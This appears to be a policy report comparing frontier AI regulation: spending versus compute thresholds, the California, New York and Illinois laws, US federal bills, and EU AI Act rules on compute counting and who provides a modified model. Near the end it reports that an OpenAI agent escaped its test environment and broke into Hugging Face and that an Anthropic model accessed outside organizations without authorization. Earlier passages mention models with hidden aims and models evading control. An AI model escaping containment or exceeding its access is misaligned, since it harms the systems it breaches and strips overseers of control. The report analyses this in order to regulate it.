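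A legislator could instead drop the proxy and make the law apply to any model with a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. But the public mostly learns about such properties from developers' own tests, so a developer could avoid the law by not testing for them. This incentive is much weaker if the developer has to run the tests anyway. A dangerous finding could sensibly add duties for firms that another trigger already covers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves cautiously allow for a trigger of this type in a note.

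Their better argument is that tests of a single model would miss some risks. This report has already discussed stolen training methods, sabotage by an employee and the combination of two models, and they describe several more. A developer might run hundreds of small models together as one system. It might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the developer's trading strategy and staff. Or it might use a model with hidden aims to train the next model or to watch its own network for intruders, and so compromise systems whose own tests had found no problem.

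Duties tied to models also need a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers constantly adjust their models and the surrounding software, and requiring a full safety report for every adjustment would be unreasonable. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that each developer report at regular intervals on whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. It would report separately on any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. Someone would still have to define "major decision", but a developer could not avoid the duty by calling a new model an update.

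The comparison with finance is also partly about speed. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, so a regulator can approve each drug. Financial products vary and change quickly, so much US regulation attaches to the firms that sell them. AI development resembles finance in this respect. But the trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest is closer to the automatic asset test for large banks than to the individual designation of AIG or MetLife.

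The $1 billion in their sample text can be money spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. Only research on broadly trained models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning across many tasks counts. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say that a statute could count only spending on compute. They estimate that between five and ten US firms are at the frontier.

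One advantage of a spending test is that a firm knows its budget before it trains anything. Another is that the total includes the cost of artificial data, failed runs and abandoned experiments, without anyone having to assign it to a particular model. Some spending is awkward to count, such as the salaries of engineers who work only partly on advanced AI or a conglomerate's use of its own data centers, but accountants deal with questions like these every year.

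Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending test to need revising less often than a compute threshold. This is more convincing for the list of leading firms than for the dollar figure. In 2025 they wrote that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, up from hundreds of millions at most for the training runs of 2023. If costs keep rising like that, firms well behind the leaders will soon routinely spend $1 billion.

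### Evasion, small firms and open weights

A developer could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among several companies, each spending just under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this tactic. Banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control, labor law can treat linked companies as one employer, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. With so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would also be easy to notice.

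This works well for subsidiaries but is less complete for independent firms that cooperate by contract, because neither controls the other. For example, one firm might pay for the computing while another designs the model. New York and Illinois have since covered some of these cases by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

The second objection is more serious. If dangerous capabilities spread to models far behind the frontier, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. If only a few firms behind the frontier were making such models, a separate law could cover them. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They have more confidence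 in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models. They still want special rules for the leading firms, since new kinds of danger would probably appear at those firms first.

That defense makes sense for a law meant mainly to discover dangers early. But the experiments with inference and added software suggest that smaller models can acquire capabilities first seen in larger ones fairly soon, so the concession also applies to the near future.

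Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, raise a related difficulty. A law can regulate a firm's decision to publish the parameters, but the firm can't control the copies afterwards. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, faced this problem when she signed the state's AI safety law in December 2025. According to her memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party has modified may describe the limits of its knowledge. This is fair to the developer, but the developer may have to report an incident without knowing what happened.

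Because a high spending threshold exempts start-ups, it should favor large incumbents less than a rule for everyone would. But a law that covers only five or ten companies gives each of them a strong reason to influence the text. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had been circulating to lawmakers. In an opinion piece, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the main bipartisan bill and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Circulating a draft is ordinary lobbying, but it shows that the regulated firms expect to help write the rules.

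Duties about procedures can also become formalities. A company can appoint a chief risk officer, publish a safety policy and hold every required meeting, and still release a dangerous model. Whether this happens depends more on what the duties require than on what triggers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo, but do not choose among them.

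### Four types of threshold

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, distinguishes four types of threshold. The report classifies training compute as a cost because developers spend it, whereas the EU AI Act and SB 1047 treat it as a property of the model.

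| Threshold | Example | When a developer can know the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Says little about what the firm's models can do |
| Cost | Training compute or its price | Before training, as an estimate | Misses gains that cost little |
| Model | Results of capability or risk tests | During or after training | Depends on how hard the testers try |
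| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Comes too late for dangers before release |

The experts considered generic developer thresholds, such as headcount, generally undesirable. They thought training compute was the best cost measure at the time, but that a law should usually combine it with something else. They found tests of risk and measures of actual impact promising for safety policy but hard to apply.

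This contradicts Ball and Ramakrishnan less than it seems to. Headcount is a bad guide because a supermarket chain can have many employees and train no frontier models. Spending on advanced AI research is also a fact about the firm, but it measures how much the firm puts into AI, so it is close to a cost threshold in the experts' scheme. Annual revenue, which California later adopted, is much more like headcount.

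### What the state laws test

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

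Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, and it may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees who report dangers. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skipped its report would break the law without facing that fine.

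New York also shifted its focus from the model to the firm within months. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to models above 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This was essentially the same trigger as SB 1047's. Hochul complained that the bill would put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates to March 27, 2026, copies California's definitions almost word for word.

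In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate nationwide.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
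|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Test of the model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Extra test of the firm | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
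| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York goes furthest towards designating firms. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it in the statement. An office in the Department of Financial Services collects the statements, charges the developers for its running costs, and publishes a list of the firms that have filed, whereas the European Commission has to publish a list of models. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement from January 2027, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

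### Whose compute and whose revenue

All three laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any later tuning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore cannot stay under the compute threshold by training a model in stages and calling each stage a separate model.

The definitions are harder to apply when one firm trains the model and another tunes it. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the line. Only the person's own compute counts under that wording, so a firm that tunes somebody else's model would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself. Illinois defines a developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original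 run. One could therefore argue that a firm which lightly tunes a huge model is training a frontier model, even if another firm did the original training. The legislature probably did not intend to cover thousands of integrators, and a court may well read the definition the same way as California's.

The state laws count affiliates' revenue but don't explicitly count their compute. A small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation therefore can't avoid the stricter duties by citing its own low sales. But if two subsidiaries each carried out part of a training run, California would have to decide whether either had used enough compute. New York and Illinois could rely on their definition of a person, which treats a group acting in concert as one person.

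Another problem with revenue is that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may have none because it has nothing yet to sell. It could train one of the world's most capable models and still not be a "large" frontier developer. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would include it. California's legislators expected the definitions to become outdated. They instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider how soon developers can know whether they qualify, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. They also stated that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

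### How far the duties reach into the firm

The three laws resemble the mixed design that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, with a trigger based partly on the model and some duties that concern the whole firm. They are more cautious about the firm than the paper is. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

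- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The duties do cover internal use. A large frontier developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must review its safety measures before it uses a model extensively inside the company, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments. A law that applied only when a model reached the public would not have covered this internal use. The obvious gap is a laboratory with investors but no revenue, which may use its models only in-house and would have none of these duties.

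The framework has to cover the other risks in Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument only in part. It must cover the security of unreleased parameters against outsiders and insiders, which includes tampering by an employee. It does not have to cover the theft of a training method, which could help a rival build an equally powerful model without stealing any parameters. When a frontier model causes harm together with other software, the risk counts only if the model contributed materially.

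The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 is broader than the rest of the law. A developer comes under the law by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but its covered employees are protected when they report catastrophic risks from any of its general models, including smaller ones. However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

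The danger of box-ticking is greatest in the frameworks. California mostly leaves their content to the developer and can fine a large developer for breaking its own promises, which gives developers a good reason to promise little. New York requires a description "in detail", and its regulator can write further rules. Illinois adds the yearly audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must assess its internal controls, and reports on whether the developer has complied. A developer with a weak framework could still pass, because the auditor checks compliance and does not certify that the models are safe. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, as an analysis for the California Assembly shows, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

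SB 53 also lacks a means of enforcement that SB 1047 included. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm further down the supply chain. SB 1047 covered fewer kinds of conduct inside the firm, but it would have let the state sue over the harm itself.

### Firms A, B and C in California

Firm A is a large frontier developer because it exceeds both of California's thresholds, with twice the compute and four times the revenue. It must publish a framework, assess its internal use and report incidents. A maximum fine would equal 0.05% of its annual revenue.

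A's duties do not cover everything that worried the banks. If A's model could break into banking software on its own and do more than $1 billion in damage, A would have to deal with that risk. If the model only helped a human criminal who supervised every step, the risk would fall outside the definition, which covers cyberattacks only when there is no meaningful human oversight. The omission is surprising, given how much current models can help a skilled attacker. The run on a healthy bank is also outside the definition, because withdrawing one's own money is neither a cyberattack nor theft. A run would also be unlikely to meet the $1 billion test, since the law does not count a fall in the bank's share price as damage to property.

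Firm B has no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53. Its tuned model took 2.3×10^26 FLOP to train in total, so it appears to be a frontier model, but B used only 3×10^25 of that, less than a third of the threshold for a frontier developer. B's payment tool and 400 customers do not change this. It is also unclear whether A would have to report an incident involving B's version, because A's duty covers "its" frontier models.

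The vetoed bill, SB 1047, could have made B a developer in its own right. B used exactly the amount of compute the bill required for that. If A's training run cost at least $100 million, B's tuning would have cost at least $15 million at the same prices, enough to meet the bill's cost test too. B would then have owed a safety plan and reasonable care for a model that it had changed and could test. When California shifted its focus to large developers, it left out the integrator, which the 2024 bill would have covered.

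In Illinois, B might count as a frontier developer under the broader reading of the definition. It would then have to produce a short report on the model and give notice of serious incidents within 72 hours, but with revenue of only $80 million it would not need a framework or an audit.

Firm C used 9% of the necessary compute and would have to use about ten times as much again before SB 53 applied. In the EU, the Commission could designate C's model by decision if tests showed it to be capable enough. No California official has a similar power, so the legislature would have to change the definition, probably long after C's customers had learned what the model could do. The $1 billion spending test would also leave out B and C unless investors gave either of them an enormous budget, and it would cover A only if A's spending on advanced AI research exceeded half of what it earns.

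### The federal proposals

For most of 2026, members of Congress tried to replace the state laws with a uniform rule. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill set requirements in tiers by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models", which is roughly the combination the states had chosen.

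By December there were three serious proposals, none yet law: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up official evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to comply with both federal and state law.

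The power to block a release shifts the focus back to the individual model, because an official must judge the model to decide whether it may be released. The states instead check whether a firm has a procedure and follows it. The MONITOR Act would go furthest toward judging models by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced one. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. A release licence would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, so a licensing law would need a separate rule for the risks of internal use.

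The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act draft would reach furthest into the firm, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see models in training and internal use, and might notice a stolen training method or a neglected security team, which a pre-release test would not reveal. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An official would have to compare each model with earlier ones to apply such a limit, so it would attach to neither a single model nor the firm's procedures. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, a long time in a field where o1-mini could undermine the reasoning behind a bill within weeks of its passage.

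The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a step that SB 53 avoided. This rule is fairly simple to apply when one developer trains, runs and sells a model by itself. But if B's agent emptied a stranger's account, a court would first have to decide whether the model was still A's or had become B's.

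## Applying the EU rules: where a model ends and who provides it, 2025 to 2026

A dispute over whether a model was still A's or had become B's could also arise in the EU. The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a model, but it does not specify when a firm that changes somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result, or how far a model can change before it counts as a new one. The European Commission gave its answers in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect.

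The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider that disagrees with them must be prepared to defend its own reading in court.

### One model over its whole life

A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the basic threshold.

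A model's life begins with its large pre-training run. Everything the provider later does to the model, or has somebody else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, before and after release. An updated version that the provider trains from the same run is therefore not a new model. The provider must keep assessing the model's systemic risks throughout its life, which may involve more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

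This removes much of the difficulty that Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. Under the guidelines, an update does not require a new classification, but the duty to assess risk continues. In practice, this duty is close to the regular reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted from firms, although it applies to each model separately rather than to the firm as a whole.

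### What goes into the count

As a general rule, a provider must count all the compute that has contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later tuning | Tests of the model, including simulated attacks |
| Producing private artificial training data, even the part the developer discards | Producing artificial data that is publicly accessible |
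| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from |
| | Failed experiments from which only the staff learned something |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |

The rule on artificial data answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

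The rule on distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's outputs, is more lenient. Suppose C trained its model on answers from a model ten times the size. C would have to count the compute used to produce the answers, unless they were public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can transfer much of a model's capability, so this exclusion could leave some very capable models below the threshold. But if the larger model's training compute did count, C might have no way to find out how much another firm had used.

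Providers can estimate the total from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak actually achieved

For example, A could reach 2×10^26 FLOP by running 50,000 chips for about 94 days, if each chip had a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and ran at half that speed. For some common types of language model, a provider can instead estimate the compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six.

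The estimate may be off by up to 30%. The true value behind C's figure of 9×10^24 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25, and the upper end is above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. A firm this close to the threshold could honestly report a number on the wrong side of it. Under the guidelines, such firms should keep monitoring their compute use, since further training may take them over. The guidelines do not require anyone to count the compute customers use to run the model, so the gains from inference are still left out.

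Under the guidelines, a provider also cannot get an exception for a highly capable model by arguing that it has good safeguards. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses risks that somebody must continuously assess and reduce. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

### Who provides a model

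A firm normally becomes a model's provider when it first supplies the model on the EU market. If firm A uploads its model to a website that hosts models for download, A is the provider, not the website. If firm B builds A's model into an agent, A remains the provider of the model and B becomes the provider of a system.

Suppose A sells its model to B in the United States, and B then sells an agent built on it to European banks. A is still the model's provider in the EU, even though it never dealt with a European customer. There is an exception if A has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, including use inside other firms' products. B then becomes the provider of the whole model.

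B would then owe the systemic-risk duties for a model that took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, even if B had never tuned it. It is fair to hold B responsible for ignoring a restriction it accepted. But B may not know how A trained the model and may be unable to correct its faults, so B would have little of the knowledge or control needed to carry out the duties. In practice, the rule probably works best by discouraging B from selling the agent in Europe.

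### The one-third criterion

A firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original was a model with systemic risk, so is the modified one, and its new provider must notify the Commission and carry out all the Article 55 duties.

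B used 3×10^25 FLOP, which is less than one third of A's compute (about 6.7×10^25 FLOP), so the criterion does not make B a provider. Yet B's tuning used three times the compute at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. If B had used the same amount to train a model from scratch, it would have owed every duty that A owes.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute if the model is larger. With a fixed threshold, a firm that tuned a very large model would become a provider after using far less new data than a firm that tuned a small one. This is a good reason for treating large and small models alike, but it assumes that the amount of new training data shows how much a model has changed. OpenAI's o1 is a counterexample, since the extra training that made it so much better than GPT-4o would probably have fallen far below the one-third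 criterion if another firm had done it.

Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that B's tuning changed the model enough to make B its provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, however, describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original compute. A small firm that read only the FAQ could reasonably conclude that only the compute threshold mattered.

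B's legal status also depends on what A tells it. If B cannot be expected to know A's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the threshold with one third of 10^25 FLOP, because A's model is in the systemic-risk category. B used nine times that amount. According to the FAQ, A must give integrators information about its model's architecture, parameters and training data, but the list does not mention training compute. A could therefore change B's status by disclosing that figure. To use the replacement threshold, B would also have to know that A's model was in the systemic-risk category. B could check the public list required by Article 52, but reports in May 2026 that three models were on it were unconfirmed.

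The Commission's earlier draft, released for consultation in April 2025, would have covered B in any case. Its threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model was roughly 3×10^24 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

| Situation | Threshold for B, in FLOP | B's compute, in FLOP | Does B exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B knows A's training compute | 6.7×10^25 | 3×10^25 | No |
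| B neither knows it nor can estimate it | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^25 | Yes |
| April 2025 draft | About 3×10^24 | 3×10^25 | Yes |
| B tunes the model three times, and the rounds are added up | 6.7×10^25 | 9×10^25 | Yes |

The last row assumes that successive modifications count together. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether they do, and advises firms to keep a running total. Adding them up would match how the Commission treats the original provider, whose later training always counts towards the same model. It would also stop B from dividing one large modification into three small ones. The right approach is less clear if B tunes the model once and two unrelated firms then tune it further. No single firm would have used more than a third of A's compute, but the model may have changed as much as if B had done all the work.

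The Commission also dropped a rule from the April draft under which a modifier could have taken on the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Suppose another firm tunes C's model with 2×10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1×10^25, above the threshold for presumed systemic risk, but the modification used less than a third of C's compute, so the firm is not a provider under the criterion. C's own model is still below the threshold. If the firm had used 4×10^24 FLOP, it would have become a provider and had to count C's compute as well as its own.

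Some firms build their models on other firms' models. The coding tool Cursor, for example, offers a model built on Kimi, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Under the guidelines, the maker of Cursor would have to compare its training compute with Moonshot's to learn whether it was likely to be the provider. The comparison may be easier than with A's model, because anyone can see how many parameters a downloadable model has and may be able to find out how much data its developer used.

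The Commission expects few modifiers to meet the criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking. It argues that modifiers that do meet it should have Article 55 duties because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that A can foresee how smaller modifications will change the risk, which is plausible if B teaches the model banking vocabulary but less so if B trains it to work alone for days.

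### Who answers for smaller changes

If B is not the provider of the tuned model, either A is responsible for it or nobody is. The law firm Orrick says neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this, but reads them as implying that A remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. An exception may apply if B puts the modified model on the market under its own name. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes firms below the threshold as providers of AI systems only.

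A would find it hard to carry out this responsibility because the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done. Orrick therefore recommends that providers write such a duty into their contracts, along with a right to inspect and limits on what customers may change. If B tunes the model on A's servers, A could also monitor the work. But A might then count as the modifier, because the guidelines treat control over the parameters as an important factor.

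None of this works well for downloadable models. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence may have no contact with the people who modify it. It can forbid certain dangerous uses, but if it restricts modification more broadly, the licence no longer counts as open-source under the Act. Developers of systemic-risk models gain little from open-source status, since they must meet all the duties anyway, but they still have no practical way to inspect what thousands of users have done with their copies.

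### Where the model ends and the system begins

The one-third criterion is based on training compute, so it applies only to changes in the model's parameters. B's payment tool adds no FLOP to B's total, and connecting the agent to more payment networks would not bring B any closer to being a model provider. Which of B's changes count toward the criterion therefore depends on where the boundary between model and system lies.

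Laws and technical standards have focused more on AI systems than on models. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models. They trace most official definitions to work by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and argue that later revisions of that work made the ambiguity worse. The AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" without first defining a model, an omission that matters mainly when two firms disagree about which of them changed a model.

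A regulator can also impose a remedy on one side of a model's boundary when the problem is on the other. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but as Sun and colleagues point out, the data might already have been embedded in the model, and changing the service would not remove it. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of faces. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law explain most of this, so the case mainly shows why a firm might want to draw the boundary in its own favor.

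Providers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The AI Office then concentrates on checking whether they keep their commitments. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

The European Commission points to several passages of the Code that deal with autonomous models and their use in agents. Under these passages, a provider should consider which tools a model can use, how closely people oversee it and how it interacts with other AI systems. When testing the model, the provider should give it software and tools like those it will probably have in real products. If A signs the Code and knows or can guess that customers will build an agent with access to payments, it should test its model as that kind of agent.

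A's assessment would still be about the model. A does not have to approve B's agent or check B's spending limits. A would also have to regard the risk as systemic. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples. A run on a healthy bank is not on that list, although under the Code, A should consider things like interactions among 400 copies of the same agent.

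Commitment 8 of the Code also requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Those given these roles must each have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment resembles California's firm-wide duties, although a property of the model triggers it. But it divides responsibility only within A, not between A and B.

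### B's duties as the provider of a system

B is clearly the provider of its agent, but the Act's main duties for systems still depend on the agent's intended purpose. The Act forbids B from using certain kinds of manipulation and requires it to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The heavier duties apply only if the agent is high-risk. An agent that moves a bank's own money probably isn't high-risk, but a system that decides whether a person gets a loan usually is.

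One of the 400 banks could change this by setting the agent to judge loan applications. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that a firm whose modification produces a high-risk system may become the provider of that modified system. The bank could therefore take on a provider's duties without training anything. When a firm modifies a model, the Act looks mainly at the amount of compute, but when a firm modifies a system, it looks largely at what the modified product is for. CERRE warns that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine.

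In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act as part of a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether some systems are high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Automation and efficiency do not count as safety functions, so a payment agent sold to save staff time would not qualify, even if its failure could cause great damage.

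The same regulation also bans firms from marketing systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban has no compute threshold, and it extends to systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It therefore covers the older image generators that worried Hacker and colleagues, without classing them as systemic. The ban works because legislators could describe the harmful output in advance, which they could not easily do for a chain of individually sensible withdrawals.

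### Who supervises a system built on a model

The Act originally let the AI Office supervise a system only if the same provider had made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities supervised other systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended Article 75 to extend the AI Office's role to systems whose model comes from the same corporate group, with some exceptions. A group can therefore no longer put its model and its chatbot under different supervisors just by assigning them to different subsidiaries. The European Commission had proposed centralizing this oversight to make it less fragmented for firms that develop both models and systems.

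If A sold its own payment agent, the AI Office would normally supervise the model and the agent together. It could trace a fault in the agent to the model and have A correct both. B is independent, so the AI Office supervises A's model while national authorities supervise B's agent. If A bought B, the AI Office would normally take over supervision of the agent, even though the agent and its risks had not changed.

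A national authority investigating B may need to know how A's model works. According to the European Commission, the authority can ask the AI Office to request that information from A. B can also complain to the AI Office if it believes that A has broken its duties. These arrangements could work well for a defect in one product, but they are less suited to a risk spread across hundreds of banks, because each authority would have to realize that its local problem was part of a larger one.

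Article 75 changes who supervises a system but adds no new duties, so an agent that is not high-risk may have a well-informed supervisor with few rules to enforce.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could answer questions and accept notifications from August 2025, but it could not enforce the model duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. C earns $20 million a year, so if the Commission had designated its model, the €15 million maximum would be most of its annual revenue.

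The first formal requests for information went out on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office and had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. The requests indicated that the office now expected providers to have checked whether their models were in the systemic-risk category and to have prepared their documents. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and integrators.

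The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In the months before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people were working on AI safety. That might be enough to follow a dozen leading developers closely, but not the thousands of firms that build on their models. This supports using the model to decide where the office looks first, even if the duties need to extend further.

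The office soon had a reason to look. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On September 11, a Commission spokesperson said that AI companies should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

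On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient and had sent them requests for information. That day in Dublin, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that she did not name the companies. A request for information is not a finding that either company broke the law.

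The Commission also consulted its scientific panel, the independent experts who can alert it to dangerous models. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control. The experts worried that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported, according to the Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

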